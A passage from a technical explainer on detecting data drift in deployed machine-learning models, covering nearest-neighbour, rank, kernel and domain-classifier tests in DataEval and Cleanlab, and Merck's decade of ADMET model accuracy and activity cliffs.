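Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee. The area shows where the cross-validation error should hold on average, but that error may be large. The South American model explains only about half of the variation in species numbers, with an RMSE of 32 species, so many predictions inside its area of applicability will be poor. Predictions outside the area may be right, but there is little basis for knowing how accurate they are. The 2026 review *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* therefore recommends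 using the method alongside an independent test.

### Applying the rule to new data over time

These maps deal with covariate shift across space. Researchers know the predictor values for the whole map in advance, so they can choose suitable folds and compute the mask once. With a deployed model, nobody knows beforehand what the inputs will look like.

A monitoring team can compute the index for each new input in almost the same way, using the means, standard deviations, importance weights and threshold from training. It shouldn't recalculate the means from live data, because if every place became 3 °C warmer, subtracting the new mean would cancel the change and hide the drift. When the team retrains the model, it has to recompute all of these values, because the importance weights may change too.

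Random folds put examples from the same period in both the training and test data, just as they do with sites from the same cluster, so the measured error can be too low for future data. It is better to train the model on earlier data and measure its error on later data, with a gap between the two about as long as the model will run before retraining.

The index can identify an unfamiliar future climate. *Conservation Challenges and Opportunities for Fokienia hodginsii in the Wuyi Mountains*, a study of a conifer under climate change, used it to find environments unlike its training data. But like the other neighbour checks, the index can't detect concept drift. If a model predicts soil carbon from only temperature and rainfall, and a farmer ploughs up a grassland where its training data were collected, the index for that field is still zero even though the soil may have lost much of its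 carbon.

Measuring how long a model stays accurate requires new labels. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) tested a satellite-image model on labelled images from later years. Its performance stayed acceptable for an average of about five years after training, and significant drift appeared after about six.

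## Testing whole batches for drift with DataEval and Cleanlab

DataEval includes a drift detector that tests the neighbour distances of a whole batch of live data at once, whereas the dissimilarity index scores one place at a time.

DataEval is an open-source library for checking computer-vision data. The company ARiA develops it with funding from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the office wants shared testing software because defence programmes have been building their own, often incompatible, tools. DataEval's intended users include data scientists, developers, and test and evaluation engineers. These engineers typically check AI systems independently of the people who built them.

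### Comparing two sets of neighbour distances

The detector defines an example's neighbour distance as its mean distance to the ten nearest reference examples. It computes this for every example in the reference set, leaving each example out of its own search because its nearest neighbour would otherwise be itself, at a distance of zero. These leave-one-out distances are the baseline for what is normal. When a live batch arrives, the detector computes the same distance for each input.

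It then compares the two sets of distances with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only their order. Suppose there are five reference distances and four live ones (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Neighbour distances |
|---|---|
| Reference set | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 |
| Live batch | 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 |

The test statistic $U$ is the number of pairs, one distance from each set, in which the live distance is larger. The live distances 1.4 and 1.5 are each larger than four reference distances, and 1.7 and 1.9 are each larger than all five, so $U=4+4+5+5=18$ out of 20 pairs. Without drift, the expected value is 10. The formula in the library's documentation gives the same answer from ranks:

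$$U=n_1n_2+\frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}-R_1=20+15-17=18.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of reference and live distances. $R_1$ is the sum of the reference distances' ranks (1, 2, 3, 4 and 7) when all nine distances are sorted together.

If nothing has changed, the live inputs are equally likely to hold any of the 126 possible sets of four ranks out of nine. Four of those sets give a $U$ of 18 or more, so $p=4/126\approx0.032$. This is below the default threshold of 0.05, so the detector reports drift. If the first live distance had been 1.2 instead of 1.4, $U$ would have been 17 and $p$ would have been $7/126\approx0.056$, so the detector would not have reported drift. Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives the AUROC, which is 0.9 in the original example.

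The test uses ranks, so a few extremely distant inputs can't trigger an alarm by themselves. It can also miss a batch in which half the inputs are farther away than usual and half are closer, because the two changes cancel out.

DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* tests the detector on photographs from the VOC 2012 dataset. The 5,717 training images are the reference set, and the 5,823 validation images stand in for live data. A pretrained network converts each photograph into 512 numbers. The detector finds no drift between the two sets. After the tutorial adds random noise to the validation images, their average neighbour distance is 20.13, compared with 18.18 within the reference set, and the detector reports drift. Three other detectors in the library give the same results. The tutorial is a useful demonstration but an easy test, because one of those three could tell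 noisy images from clean ones almost perfectly.

### Finding when the drift began

A single p-value for a month of data doesn't show when the change happened. In chunked mode, the detector splits the reference data into chunks and computes the mean neighbour distance for each. It sets a lower and an upper bound from the variation between these means, then flags any chunk of live data whose mean falls outside them.

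The tutorial adds noise to the last 60% of the validation images and divides the full validation set into five chunks. The bounds are 17.78 and 18.59.

| Chunk | Share of images with noise | Mean neighbour distance | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18.01 | No |
| 2 | 0% | 18.34 | No |
| 3 | 96% | 20.10 | Yes |
| 4 | 100% | 20.31 | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 20.12 | Yes |

The alarm comes in the right chunk, but that locates the start of the noise only to within about 1,100 images. Noise adds about 2 to the average distance, and the upper bound is about 0.4 above normal, so roughly a fifth of a chunk has to be noisy to trigger an alarm. Smaller chunks would locate the start more precisely, but their means vary more, so the bounds would have to be wider.

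DataEval keeps the reference set fixed by default but lets users update it as new data arrives. Updating is useful after the team has checked and accepted a change, but automatic updates could hide slow drift.

### When ordinary new data looks too far away

The leave-one-out baseline, like any threshold based on the training examples' own distances, can be too strict if the embedding network was trained on the reference set. Suppose reference examples average 0.8 from their neighbours and ordinary new examples average 1.0. The detector would then flag any reasonably large batch, even on the model's first day. This problem doesn't appear in the tutorial because its network was trained on other photographs.

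Near-duplicates in the reference set, such as successive video frames, have the same effect with any network. Each frame has another very close to it, so the baseline distances are too small, just as clustered field sites make distances between random folds too small.

It is safer to use held-out data as the reference set, because the network has then trained on neither the reference data nor the live data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) did this when comparing drift tests in *Failing Loudly*. They used training images to fit the methods that compressed each image into fewer numbers, but ran the drift tests between held-out validation images and shifted test images. But distances to held-out data don't directly show whether the training set contains anything similar to the live data. To check this, a team can keep searching the training set but take its baseline from a calibration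 set.

Another detector in the library requires held-out data and uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which values have to move to turn one distribution into another. For each number in the embedding, DataEval divides the distance between training and live data by the distance between training and held-out data. It reports drift if any of these ratios exceeds 1.4. A gap that appears between the training set and any fresh data affects both distances, so it largely cancels out.

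### Live data crowded into one part of the training set

A held-out reference set doesn't help if the live data stays close to the training data but covers only part of it. Suppose the training set has two clusters of the same shape and size, A and B, with 100 points each, and all 100 live points fall in A. Every live point has training points nearby, so neighbour distances don't grow and the one-sided test doesn't detect the change. Chunked mode also has a lower bound, but it wouldn't help here because the distances don't shrink noticeably either.

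If A and B are two classes, this is an extreme case of label shift. For example, a spam filter that suddenly received only spam could pass the distance test every day.

An older test, which Schilling published in 1986, can detect the change. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, calls it probably the best-known test based on nearest neighbours. It mixes the training and live points together, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point in the mixture, and computes the share of neighbours that come from the same sample as the point itself:

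$$T=\frac{\text{number of neighbours from the same sample}}{Nk},$$

where $N$ is the total number of points. If the two samples have the same distribution, they are well mixed, and a point often finds neighbours from the other sample. A high share means that each sample is clumping together somewhere.

In the example, cluster A has 200 points, half training and half live. Each of them has 199 possible neighbours there, 99 of which come from its own sample. Points in B have only training neighbours, so their share is 1. The expected overall share is

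$$\frac{200\times\frac{99}{199}+100\times1}{300}\approx0.665.$$

If the live points had been spread over the clusters in the same way as the training points, the 200 training points would expect a share of 199/299 and the 100 live points a share of 99/299:

$$\frac{200\times\frac{199}{299}+100\times\frac{99}{299}}{300}\approx0.554.$$

A permutation test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. As *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) explains, the neighbours stay the same however the points are labelled, so the computer needs to find them only once. The computer then repeatedly shuffles the labels "training" and "live" and recalculates the share each time. With one neighbour per point in two dimensions, the shuffled shares would typically vary by about 0.03, so a difference of 0.11 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

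The share is hard to interpret without its expected value. With 10,000 training points and 100 live ones, the expected share without drift is already 0.98, because almost every neighbour of a training point is another training point. Complete separation of the two samples would raise the share only to 1. Comparing the live batch with a random training sample of about the same size makes the result easier to interpret.

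The test also takes more computation than a distance check. Each live batch changes the mixture, so the neighbours of training points can change too. *Trust The Typical* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, argues that recalculating the neighbours for every batch takes too much computation to be practical at large scale. The test may therefore suit a nightly or weekly check better than a live service.

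### Changes in spread that Schilling's count can miss

Schilling's count can also miss differences in spread when the data have many dimensions, as embeddings usually do. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared several tests on pairs of simulated samples, with 250 points in each sample and between 2 and 2,500 dimensions. When the two samples had the same centre but different spreads, the classic count with one neighbour per point lost almost all its ability to detect the difference in high dimensions.

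*Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (Chen, 2026) explains why Schilling's count can miss a change in spread. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour tends to be closer to the centre of the data than a typical point is. If the live data is more spread out, the points closer to the centre mostly come from the training set. Training points then have more neighbours from their own sample, and live points have fewer. Suppose about half of each sample's neighbours normally come from that same sample, and the shares change to 80% for training points and 20% for live points. The overall share is still 50%, so Schilling's count doesn't change.

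A test that Chen and Friedman published in 2017 addresses this by using the difference between the two counts as well as their total. For simulated data whose dimension grows slowly with the sample size, Chen proved that the difference detects small changes in spread that the total misses. When the live data moves to a different place without changing its spread, both counts rise equally, so the total is the useful signal.

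Zakharov and colleagues instead count only the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. Their test detected changes in spread better than the other four they compared, but none of their live samples was less spread out than the reference sample. The test raises an alarm only when the count is high, so Chen's analysis suggests that in high dimensions it could miss live data that has become less varied, such as when a camera keeps sending almost the same picture.

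The method of calculating the p-value also affects the false-alarm rate. Zakharov and colleagues ran their test on embeddings of scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-4. When they used a theoretical formula for the p-value, the false-alarm rate could differ from the intended 5%. Calculating the p-value by shuffling the labels kept the rate close to 5%, and the test still distinguished human from machine text well.

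### Cleanlab's test of collection order

The tests so far require data divided into a reference set and a live batch. *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) introduces a test for a single dataset, kept in the order it was collected. The test checks whether examples with similar content also tend to be close together in that order, which would suggest that the data changed during collection. It is part of Cleanlab, an open-source package for finding problems in datasets. The careers network Handshake has since acquired the company behind the package, and Cleanlab has promised in its *Letter from the CEO* that the package will remain open source.

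The test first finds each example's ten nearest neighbours by content, usually from embeddings. For every pair of neighbours, it records how far apart they are in the collection order. The 8th and 108th examples, for instance, have an index distance of 100. If the order doesn't matter, index distances between neighbours should look like those between randomly chosen examples. For $N$ examples, the share of all pairs with an index distance of at most $d$ is

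$$B(d)=\sum_{d'=1}^{d}\frac{2(N-d')}{N(N-1)}.$$

If $\widehat F(d)$ is the same share for pairs of neighbours, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$T=\max_d\left|\widehat F(d)-B(d)\right|.$$

This is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The usual formula for its p-value assumes independent observations, but the pairs aren't independent because one example can appear in many of them. Cummings and colleagues instead shuffle the order of the dataset 25 times and recompute $T$ each time. Counting how many shuffled values exceed the real one could never give a p-value below 1/26, or about 0.038, so they fit a smooth curve to the 25 values to estimate smaller p-values. This is faster than running more shuffles, but it makes very small p-values depend on the fitted curve.

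They first tested the method on three kinds of simulated data, each with 1,000 two-dimensional points. In one, the centres of ten clusters moved gradually during collection. In another, the clusters suddenly became more spread out halfway through. In the third, the overall distribution stayed the same, but each point depended on the three before it. They ran the test 50 times on each kind of data and on shuffled versions of it.

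The neighbour test was the only one of three methods that reliably distinguished the original order from the shuffled one in all three cases. A standard test for correlation over time detected the dependent points very well but struggled with the sudden change in spread, because successive points are almost unrelated except at the change itself. The third method, which measures how well a simple summary of earlier data fits later data, did poorly in the first two cases. The comparison included none of the tests above, so it doesn't show whether the neighbour test beats them.

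The researchers then used CIFAR-10 photographs, with embeddings from a pretrained network:

| Order of the photographs | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | P-values spread evenly, as expected without drift |
| Sorted by class | 10,000 | Low p-values in almost every run |
| Some classes gradually became more common | 5,000 | Low p-values in almost every run |
| Random, except for 250 consecutive aeroplanes in the middle | 2,500 | Low p-values in almost every run |

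All three kinds of non-random order consist of familiar pictures, so a one-sided distance test might well have missed them.

The test can also help locate the problem. Cummings and colleagues calculate a similar statistic for each example using only the pairs that include it, then convert that statistic to a score between 0 and 1. A low score means the example's neighbours have an unusual pattern of positions in the order. When they plotted the scores in collection order, the block of aeroplanes appeared as a clear dip. These scores are for examining a dataset after the test gives a low p-value, not for flagging individual inputs.

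### Using the order test on training data followed by live data

A team can use the order test for monitoring by running it on a combined log, with the training data first and the live data after it in order of arrival. If the two parts are equally large and completely different, every example's neighbours come from its own half. About 89% of neighbour pairs are then within a third of the log's length of each other, compared with about 56% of random pairs, so $T$ is about 0.33. In the example with clusters A and B, $T$ would be only about 0.07 if the training points were in random order, but the distance test gives no signal there.

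The training part needs shuffling first, because datasets often come sorted by class or source, and the CIFAR-10 results show that sorting alone produces a low p-value. After shuffling, a low p-value indicates either a difference between training and live data or a pattern within the live data. The live part should stay in its original order so that the test can detect a gradual change.

Live data can contain patterns that aren't drift. A customer may send five similar emails in a row, or a camera may record hundreds of nearly identical frames. The order test flags these as violations, as it is meant to, but they don't mean the model needs retraining. Keeping one frame per minute or one email per customer removes many such alarms.

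$T$ also depends on the relative size of the two parts. If live data makes up only 1% of the log, $T$ is about 0.01 even when that data is completely different from the training set. As with Schilling's test, it is better to use a random sample of training data about as large as the live batch.

### Kernel tests, domain classifiers and tests on model outputs

For embeddings, the most common alternative to nearest-neighbour drift tests is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel test. A kernel gives two inputs a similarity close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. MMD adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average within the live batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is near zero if both have the same distribution.

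MMD can detect the crowded batch that the distance test misses. Suppose points in the same cluster have an average similarity of 0.6 and points in different clusters have a similarity of 0. The average similarity is about 0.3 within the training set, 0.6 within the live batch and 0.3 between them, so the squared MMD is about $0.3+0.6-2\times0.3=0.3$. However, MMD compares every pair of points, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size. When Zakharov and colleagues timed the tests on samples of up to 32,768 points, MMD ran out of graphics-card memory earlier than the neighbour tests.

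A domain classifier is a second model trained to tell reference inputs from live ones. If it does no better than guessing on examples it hasn't seen, there is no sign of drift. In the two-cluster example, the best possible classifier predicts "live" for A and "training" for B, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. In the VOC tutorial, DataEval reports drift when the AUROC is above 0.55. A domain classifier can also show which features differ most, but each check requires training several models.

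The third alternative is to test the deployed model's outputs. If a spam filter normally marks 10% of messages as spam and now marks 40%, something has changed. DataEval can also check whether predictions have become less certain. This check ignores changes that don't affect the model's confidence, such as a harmless change in lighting, but it also misses inputs the model confidently gets wrong.

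Rabanser and colleagues compared these three approaches in 2019 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered test images in many ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class. The table shows how often each approach detected the change at a 5% significance level, averaged over all the alterations.

| Test | 10 live images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
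| Classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the deployed classifier's probabilities worked best overall, and it needs no extra model. The researchers tested each class's probability separately and used a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. The domain classifier did badly on small batches, partly because it needed half of the images for training. The averages include some very slight alterations, so they don't predict how often a test would detect a particular change.

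Rabanser and colleagues didn't include a neighbour test, but Zakharov and colleagues did. In their simulations, the best test depended on how the samples differed. When the samples had different centres, MMD and a classic test that compares averages did better than the neighbour tests. When they had different spreads, the one-sided neighbour count did best and MMD was second. They also used the tests to find invented answers from two language models by comparing each model's internal representation of the prompt with that of the answer. The one-sided count had a higher AUROC than MMD in five of six comparisons, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.03.

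The VOC tutorial suggests running several tests and taking a majority vote, which reduces false alarms. But different tests detect different changes, so a majority vote can miss a real problem that only one test detects. It may be better to look at the data when the tests disagree. For example, if MMD detects drift but neighbour distances haven't grown, the live inputs are probably similar to training examples but arriving in different proportions.

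### Small batches miss drift and large ones flag trivial differences

The results of all these tests depend heavily on batch size. For the Mann-Whitney test with a reference set much larger than the batch, a standard approximation gives the minimum AUROC of the neighbour distances that triggers an alarm at the 0.05 threshold.

| Live inputs in the batch | AUROC needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 |
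| 100 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.515 |
| 10,000 | 0.505 |

The test would miss a shift with an AUROC of 0.60 about half the time in a batch of 20 inputs. In a batch of 10,000, it would usually flag a shift with an AUROC of 0.51, where live inputs would be farther away in only 51 of every 100 comparisons.

Drift is harder to detect when it affects only part of a batch. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the test on class probabilities detected 64% of changes from 100 images when every image had changed, but only 25% when a tenth had. With 1,000 images, the figures were 84% and 54%. Label shift was also hard to detect. When some images of one class were removed, the test detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. *Half-KFN* (2024) introduces a method of the same name that uses farthest instead of nearest neighbours and is meant for batches in which only a small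 share of inputs has drifted.

Large samples have the opposite problem. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as coming from the same distribution. The shift arose mainly because the 6s in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. Comparing the two sets of 6s directly gave a p-value of about 0.0000000003, but the difference didn't harm the classifier. A small p-value shows that a difference is probably real but doesn't measure its size. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, warns that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can raise constant alarms on large datasets.

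One remedy is to require a minimum difference as well as a low p-value. DataEval does something similar in a detector that compresses and rebuilds images, then measures the error. It treats batches of more than 75 images as if they had 75 when calculating significance, so the average error has to rise by at least about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, however large the batch is. For example, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in a batch of 10,000 images would normally be 10 standard errors, but the detector counts it as 0.87, which is below the 1.64 needed for an alarm.

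This limit can also hide a serious problem in a small group of images. If 5% of images have errors three standard deviations above normal and the rest are unchanged, the average rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, so the detector is unlikely to report drift even if there are 500 such images. The documentation describes no such limit for the neighbour detector, so a team with large batches should check the increase in distance as well as the p-value.

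Teams can use held-out data to choose a batch size and threshold before deployment. They can draw many random batches of the planned size and run the test on each to measure the false-alarm rate. They can then add a known change, such as blur in 10% of the images, and see how often the test detects it. This also shows whether the data's natural order causes false alarms. In the VOC tutorial, the domain classifier had an AUROC of 0.624 on the first chunk of unaltered images. That was below the tutorial's upper bound of 0.65 for chunks, but its 0.55 threshold for the whole batch would have caused a false alarm.

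Repeated testing adds false alarms. A team that tests one batch a day at the 0.05 threshold can expect about 18 a year even if nothing changes. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would reduce this to about one a year if the results were independent, but it would also delay detection by a day. The results aren't fully independent, because every test uses the same reference set.

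## Ten years of Merck's drug-property models

Drift tests compare inputs, so they can't show whether a model's errors have grown. Drug companies can check this directly by comparing a model's predictions with their laboratories' later measurements of the same molecules. At Merck, ten years of these comparisons showed that accuracy varied greatly from one model version to the next, and that molecules unlike the training examples did not explain the variation.

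The models predict a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). Poor ADMET properties account for up to half of the failures in drug development, according to *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, so companies want to know about them before paying for animal tests. Models that predict a molecule's behaviour from its structure are called QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models. They assume that similar molecules usually behave similarly, so they are a natural place to use training-data neighbours.

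### Tanimoto similarity

Chemists often describe a molecule by its fingerprint, a list of the structural features it contains. In one common type, each feature is an atom together with the atoms around it. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$T(A,B)=\frac{c}{a+b-c}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of features in the two molecules, and $c$ is the number they share. Similarity ranges from 0 for fingerprints with no features in common to 1 for identical fingerprints.

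Suppose a molecule has 40 features, the same molecule without one chlorine atom has 36, and they share 34. Their similarity is $T=34/(40+36-34)=34/42\approx0.81$, so the distance between them, $1-T$, is 0.19. Removing one atom changes several features because it also changes the surroundings of nearby atoms.

Tanimoto similarity gives every feature the same weight, unlike the dissimilarity index for maps. The two molecules will therefore have a high similarity score even if the missing chlorine atom controls how the drug binds to a protein.

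### Similar molecules usually have smaller errors

Merck researchers first used old data to test whether similarity could predict a model's errors. In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) ran cross-validation on 20 of the company's datasets to find measures that separated well-predicted molecules from badly predicted ones. Similarity to the nearest training molecule worked well. So did the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity, which is much like the local point density used for maps.

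The result did not depend on the type of model or on how the researchers described the molecules. It held even when they measured similarity with different features from the ones the model used. The pattern was weaker in many of the datasets with very varied molecules. Among these, it appeared stronger where similar structures more reliably had similar activities.

The European project CAESAR found the same pattern in a model that predicts whether a chemical harms development before or after birth. Cassano, Manganaro and colleagues (2010), in *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity*, trained a random forest on 80% of their chemicals and tested it on the remaining 58. They averaged each test chemical's similarity to the three chemicals most like it, using a score that combined fingerprints with counts of atoms, rings and chemical groups.

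| Prediction | Chemicals | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 0.829 | 0.085 |
| Wrong | 9 | 0.717 | 0.062 |

The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap. If both were normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.75 would flag about six of the nine wrong predictions and about nine of the correct ones. The search for similar chemicals also covered the test set, so the score doesn't measure only distance from the training data.

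The CAESAR software shows users the six most similar training chemicals, with the measured and predicted result for each. Cassano and colleagues advise checking how similar these chemicals are and whether the model predicted them correctly. The random forest classified all its training chemicals correctly, so predictions from cross-validation would be more informative for the second check.

### Scoring each version on new molecules

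Merck regularly updates its ADMET models. Before adding new molecules to the training set for the next version, the company can compare their measured values with the current version's predictions. This test is more realistic than cross-validation because it uses the molecules that chemists went on to study. *Prediction Accuracy of Production ADMET Models as a Function of Version* (Sheridan, Culberson and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of these comparisons over ten years.

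The paper's main example is a test of how easily molecules pass through a layer of cells. Models of this property were generally good enough to help chemists choose which molecules to make, but their RMSE varied greatly between versions and was sometimes very poor.

The researchers' explanation was activity cliffs, which are large differences in measured value between molecules with similar structures. For all the company's ADMET properties, predictions were less accurate when new molecules behaved differently from similar molecules in the training set. The researchers rejected two other explanations: that the new molecules' measured values lay outside the usual range of the training data, and that chemists had moved into unfamiliar regions of chemical space, which a distance check is designed to detect.

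The explanation is partly true by definition, because any model that relies on similar molecules will tend to be wrong about a molecule that behaves differently from them. If a model averages the neighbours' values, its prediction error is the difference between the new molecule's value and that average. The finding that large changes in error did not come from changes in distance is more useful for monitoring, because it means an alarm based on distance could have missed them.

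### Activity cliffs

Activity cliffs have no standard definition. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, counted two molecules as a cliff if they were more than 90% similar on at least one of three measures and their potency differed at least tenfold. Some cliffs are far steeper. *Enhancing hERG Risk Assessment with Interpretable Classificatory and Regression Models* compares how two molecules that differ by one chlorine atom affect hERG, a channel in heart cells that drugs can dangerously block. The measured value was 23.5 micromolar with the chlorine and 0.00285 micromolar without it, a difference of more than 8,000-fold.

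Cliffs can also be common. After fixing a software bug, van Tilborg and colleagues (2023) reported in a *Correction* to their paper that 48% of the molecules tested against one blood-clotting protein belonged to at least one cliff. All 24 prediction methods in the original comparison struggled with cliff molecules, and deep learning did worse than simpler models that used standard molecular features. The correction did not change these conclusions.

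Other studies support Merck's explanation. *Anatomy of potency predictions focusing on structural analogues with increasing potency differences* reports that errors grew as test molecules differed more in potency from related training molecules. *A systematic study of key elements underlying molecular property prediction* found that errors tended to be larger on datasets with a larger share of cliff molecules. An average error can hide the problem, so *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) proposes reporting errors by how steep the cliffs around each molecule are.

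Some apparent cliffs are mistakes in the data. *Evaluating Drug–Drug Interactions by Constructing Advanced Machine Learning Models* covers models of drugs that block two transporters, proteins that pump substances out of cells. The researchers remeasured eight training molecules that had caused large errors for similar molecules. Most of the old values had overstated potency, by 395-fold on average. With the corrected values, the prediction for the gout drug febuxostat was off by a factor of 3.6, an error 45 times smaller than before.

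### Why both Merck findings can be true

The 2004 researchers compared individual molecules, whereas the 2022 researchers compared whole batches of new molecules. Distance can explain why errors differ between molecules without explaining why they differ between batches, if the mix of familiar and unfamiliar molecules stays about the same from batch to batch but the number of cliffs changes.

Suppose there are two batches of 100 new molecules, and 80 molecules in each batch are similar to the training data (the numbers are invented). Errors are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.3 means the prediction is off by a factor of two, and an error of 1.5 means it is off by a factor of about 32.

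| New molecules | Ordinary batch | Batch with cliffs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training molecules, with similar values | 80, with errors of 0.3 | 70, with errors of 0.3 |
| Similar to training molecules, with very different values | None | 10, with errors of 1.5 |
| Unlike the training molecules | 20, with errors of 0.6 | 20, with errors of 0.6 |
| **RMSE of the batch** | **0.38** | **0.60** |

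The distances are the same in both batches, so a drift test on distance would miss the rise in RMSE of more than half. But if a team pools five ordinary batches with one that has cliffs, the RMSE is 0.37 for similar molecules and 0.60 for unfamiliar ones, so distance still indicates which predictions are less reliable.

The pattern in the 2004 datasets fits this account. Where there are few cliffs, similar structures reliably have similar activities, so a close neighbour is good evidence that the prediction is right.

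Distance also matters a great deal for molecules very unlike the training data. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on six public ADMET datasets, holding back groups of molecules that were both unusual and far from most others. Across the datasets, the median increase in error was 87% compared with a more ordinary test set, for which they also held back whole groups of molecules but chose them without regard to how unusual they were.

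The worst failure was in predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The model's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.409, which is worse than guessing. The more unusual test molecules were less likely to enter the brain, but the model gave them higher scores. A more complex network reached 0.659 on the same molecules, so the reversal depended on the model, though performance still dropped.

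Whether a molecule counts as unfamiliar also depends on how chemists describe it. Zheng and colleagues ranked molecules by unfamiliarity, once using fingerprints and once using physical and chemical properties, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.20. Natural products from the sea could have fingerprints close to the training data but physical and chemical properties far outside its range. A team that finds no movement in chemical space with one description should therefore check with a second before ruling movement out.

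### Comparing new measurements with their neighbours' values

Merck's experience suggests a further check for teams that eventually receive correct answers. For each newly measured molecule, the team finds the $k$ nearest training molecules and subtracts their average value from the new one:

$$g(x)=y-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i.$$

Here $y$ is the new measurement and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the neighbours' measurements. If three neighbours have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, a new value of 1.2 gives a gap of 0.1, and one of 2.6 gives a gap of 1.5. The same calculation on a calibration set shows how large the gap normally is.

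The gap is most useful alongside distance, because the same gap can mean different things for familiar and unfamiliar molecules.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Small distance** | The training data covers this molecule well. If the prediction was still wrong, the model probably has a fault. | The cause may be an activity cliff, a bad measurement or concept drift. Measure the molecule and its neighbours again. |
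| **Large distance** | The neighbours' values happened to match. A few such matches are weak evidence that the model works for molecules like this. | The training data doesn't cover this kind of molecule. Measure more of them and retrain the model. |

Once a measurement arrives, the team can calculate the prediction error directly and use the gap to help explain it, much as neighbours' labels help explain a misclassified image in Google's service. When the gap is large, a different model trained on the same data might do no better.

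Looking at many gaps together can help separate the causes. Cliffs should raise some values and lower others, whereas a change in the laboratory's method may move most values in the same direction. The average gap in a batch would therefore show a change in method, and the average size of the gaps, ignoring sign, would show an increase in cliffs.

Chemists are trying to improve their molecules, so a one-sided gap may also mean that new ones are consistently better than their neighbours. The team can check whether the laboratory's method has changed by measuring some old molecules again and comparing the results with the original values.

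The check covers only molecules that someone has measured, and chemists choose these partly because the model's predictions for them look promising. Before a measurement arrives, a team can at least check whether the neighbours' values agree. If the values of two close neighbours differ a hundredfold, the new molecule is near a known cliff, and their average is a poor guide to its value.

### What retraining changes

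When a newly measured molecule joins the training set, the next version of the model can use it to predict similar molecules. In the companion study *Stability of Prediction in Production ADMET Models as a Function of Version*, Sheridan (2022) followed the predictions of Merck's random forests for six ADMET properties over ten years. For most molecules, every version gave similar predictions. For a small minority, the prediction changed substantially within a few versions, usually becoming more accurate.

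New measurements of similar molecules are a likely reason for these improvements. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* reports that models often miss a cliff when neither molecule's value is known, but detect many more when given the measured value of one. Deleting cliff molecules from the training set to smooth the data would lose this information.

Frequent retraining should help for the same reason. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the drug company Biogen tested models of six properties on 120 sets of new data collected over 20 months (*Prospective Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms*). Retraining on a fixed schedule improved accuracy, and retraining more often generally improved it further. Adjusting the models' settings made little difference.

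### How 15 laboratory tests changed over time

*Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a drug company's data drifts, which neither Merck's ADMET record nor Biogen's retraining results show. It used internal company data from 15 laboratory tests, each covering about 5,000 to 92,000 molecules. Seven tests measured activity against a particular protein for a single project, and the other eight measured ADMET properties for many projects.

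The researchers sorted each test's molecules by measurement date and divided them into five periods of roughly equal size. They trained models on the first one, two or three periods, used the next period to choose and calibrate the models, and evaluated them on the period after that. The models predicted whether a molecule would have the desired result, such as being active against the target protein or not blocking the heart channel. The table shows the share of molecules that had the desired result.

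| Laboratory test | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project test 1 | 68% | 53% | 42% | 24% | 36% |
| Project test 3 | 78% | 69% | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| Project test 7 | 30% | 72% | 47% | 19% | 8% |
| Solubility | 47% | 47% | 49% | 53% | 43% |
| Heart-channel blocking | 56% | 69% | 73% | 72% | 78% |

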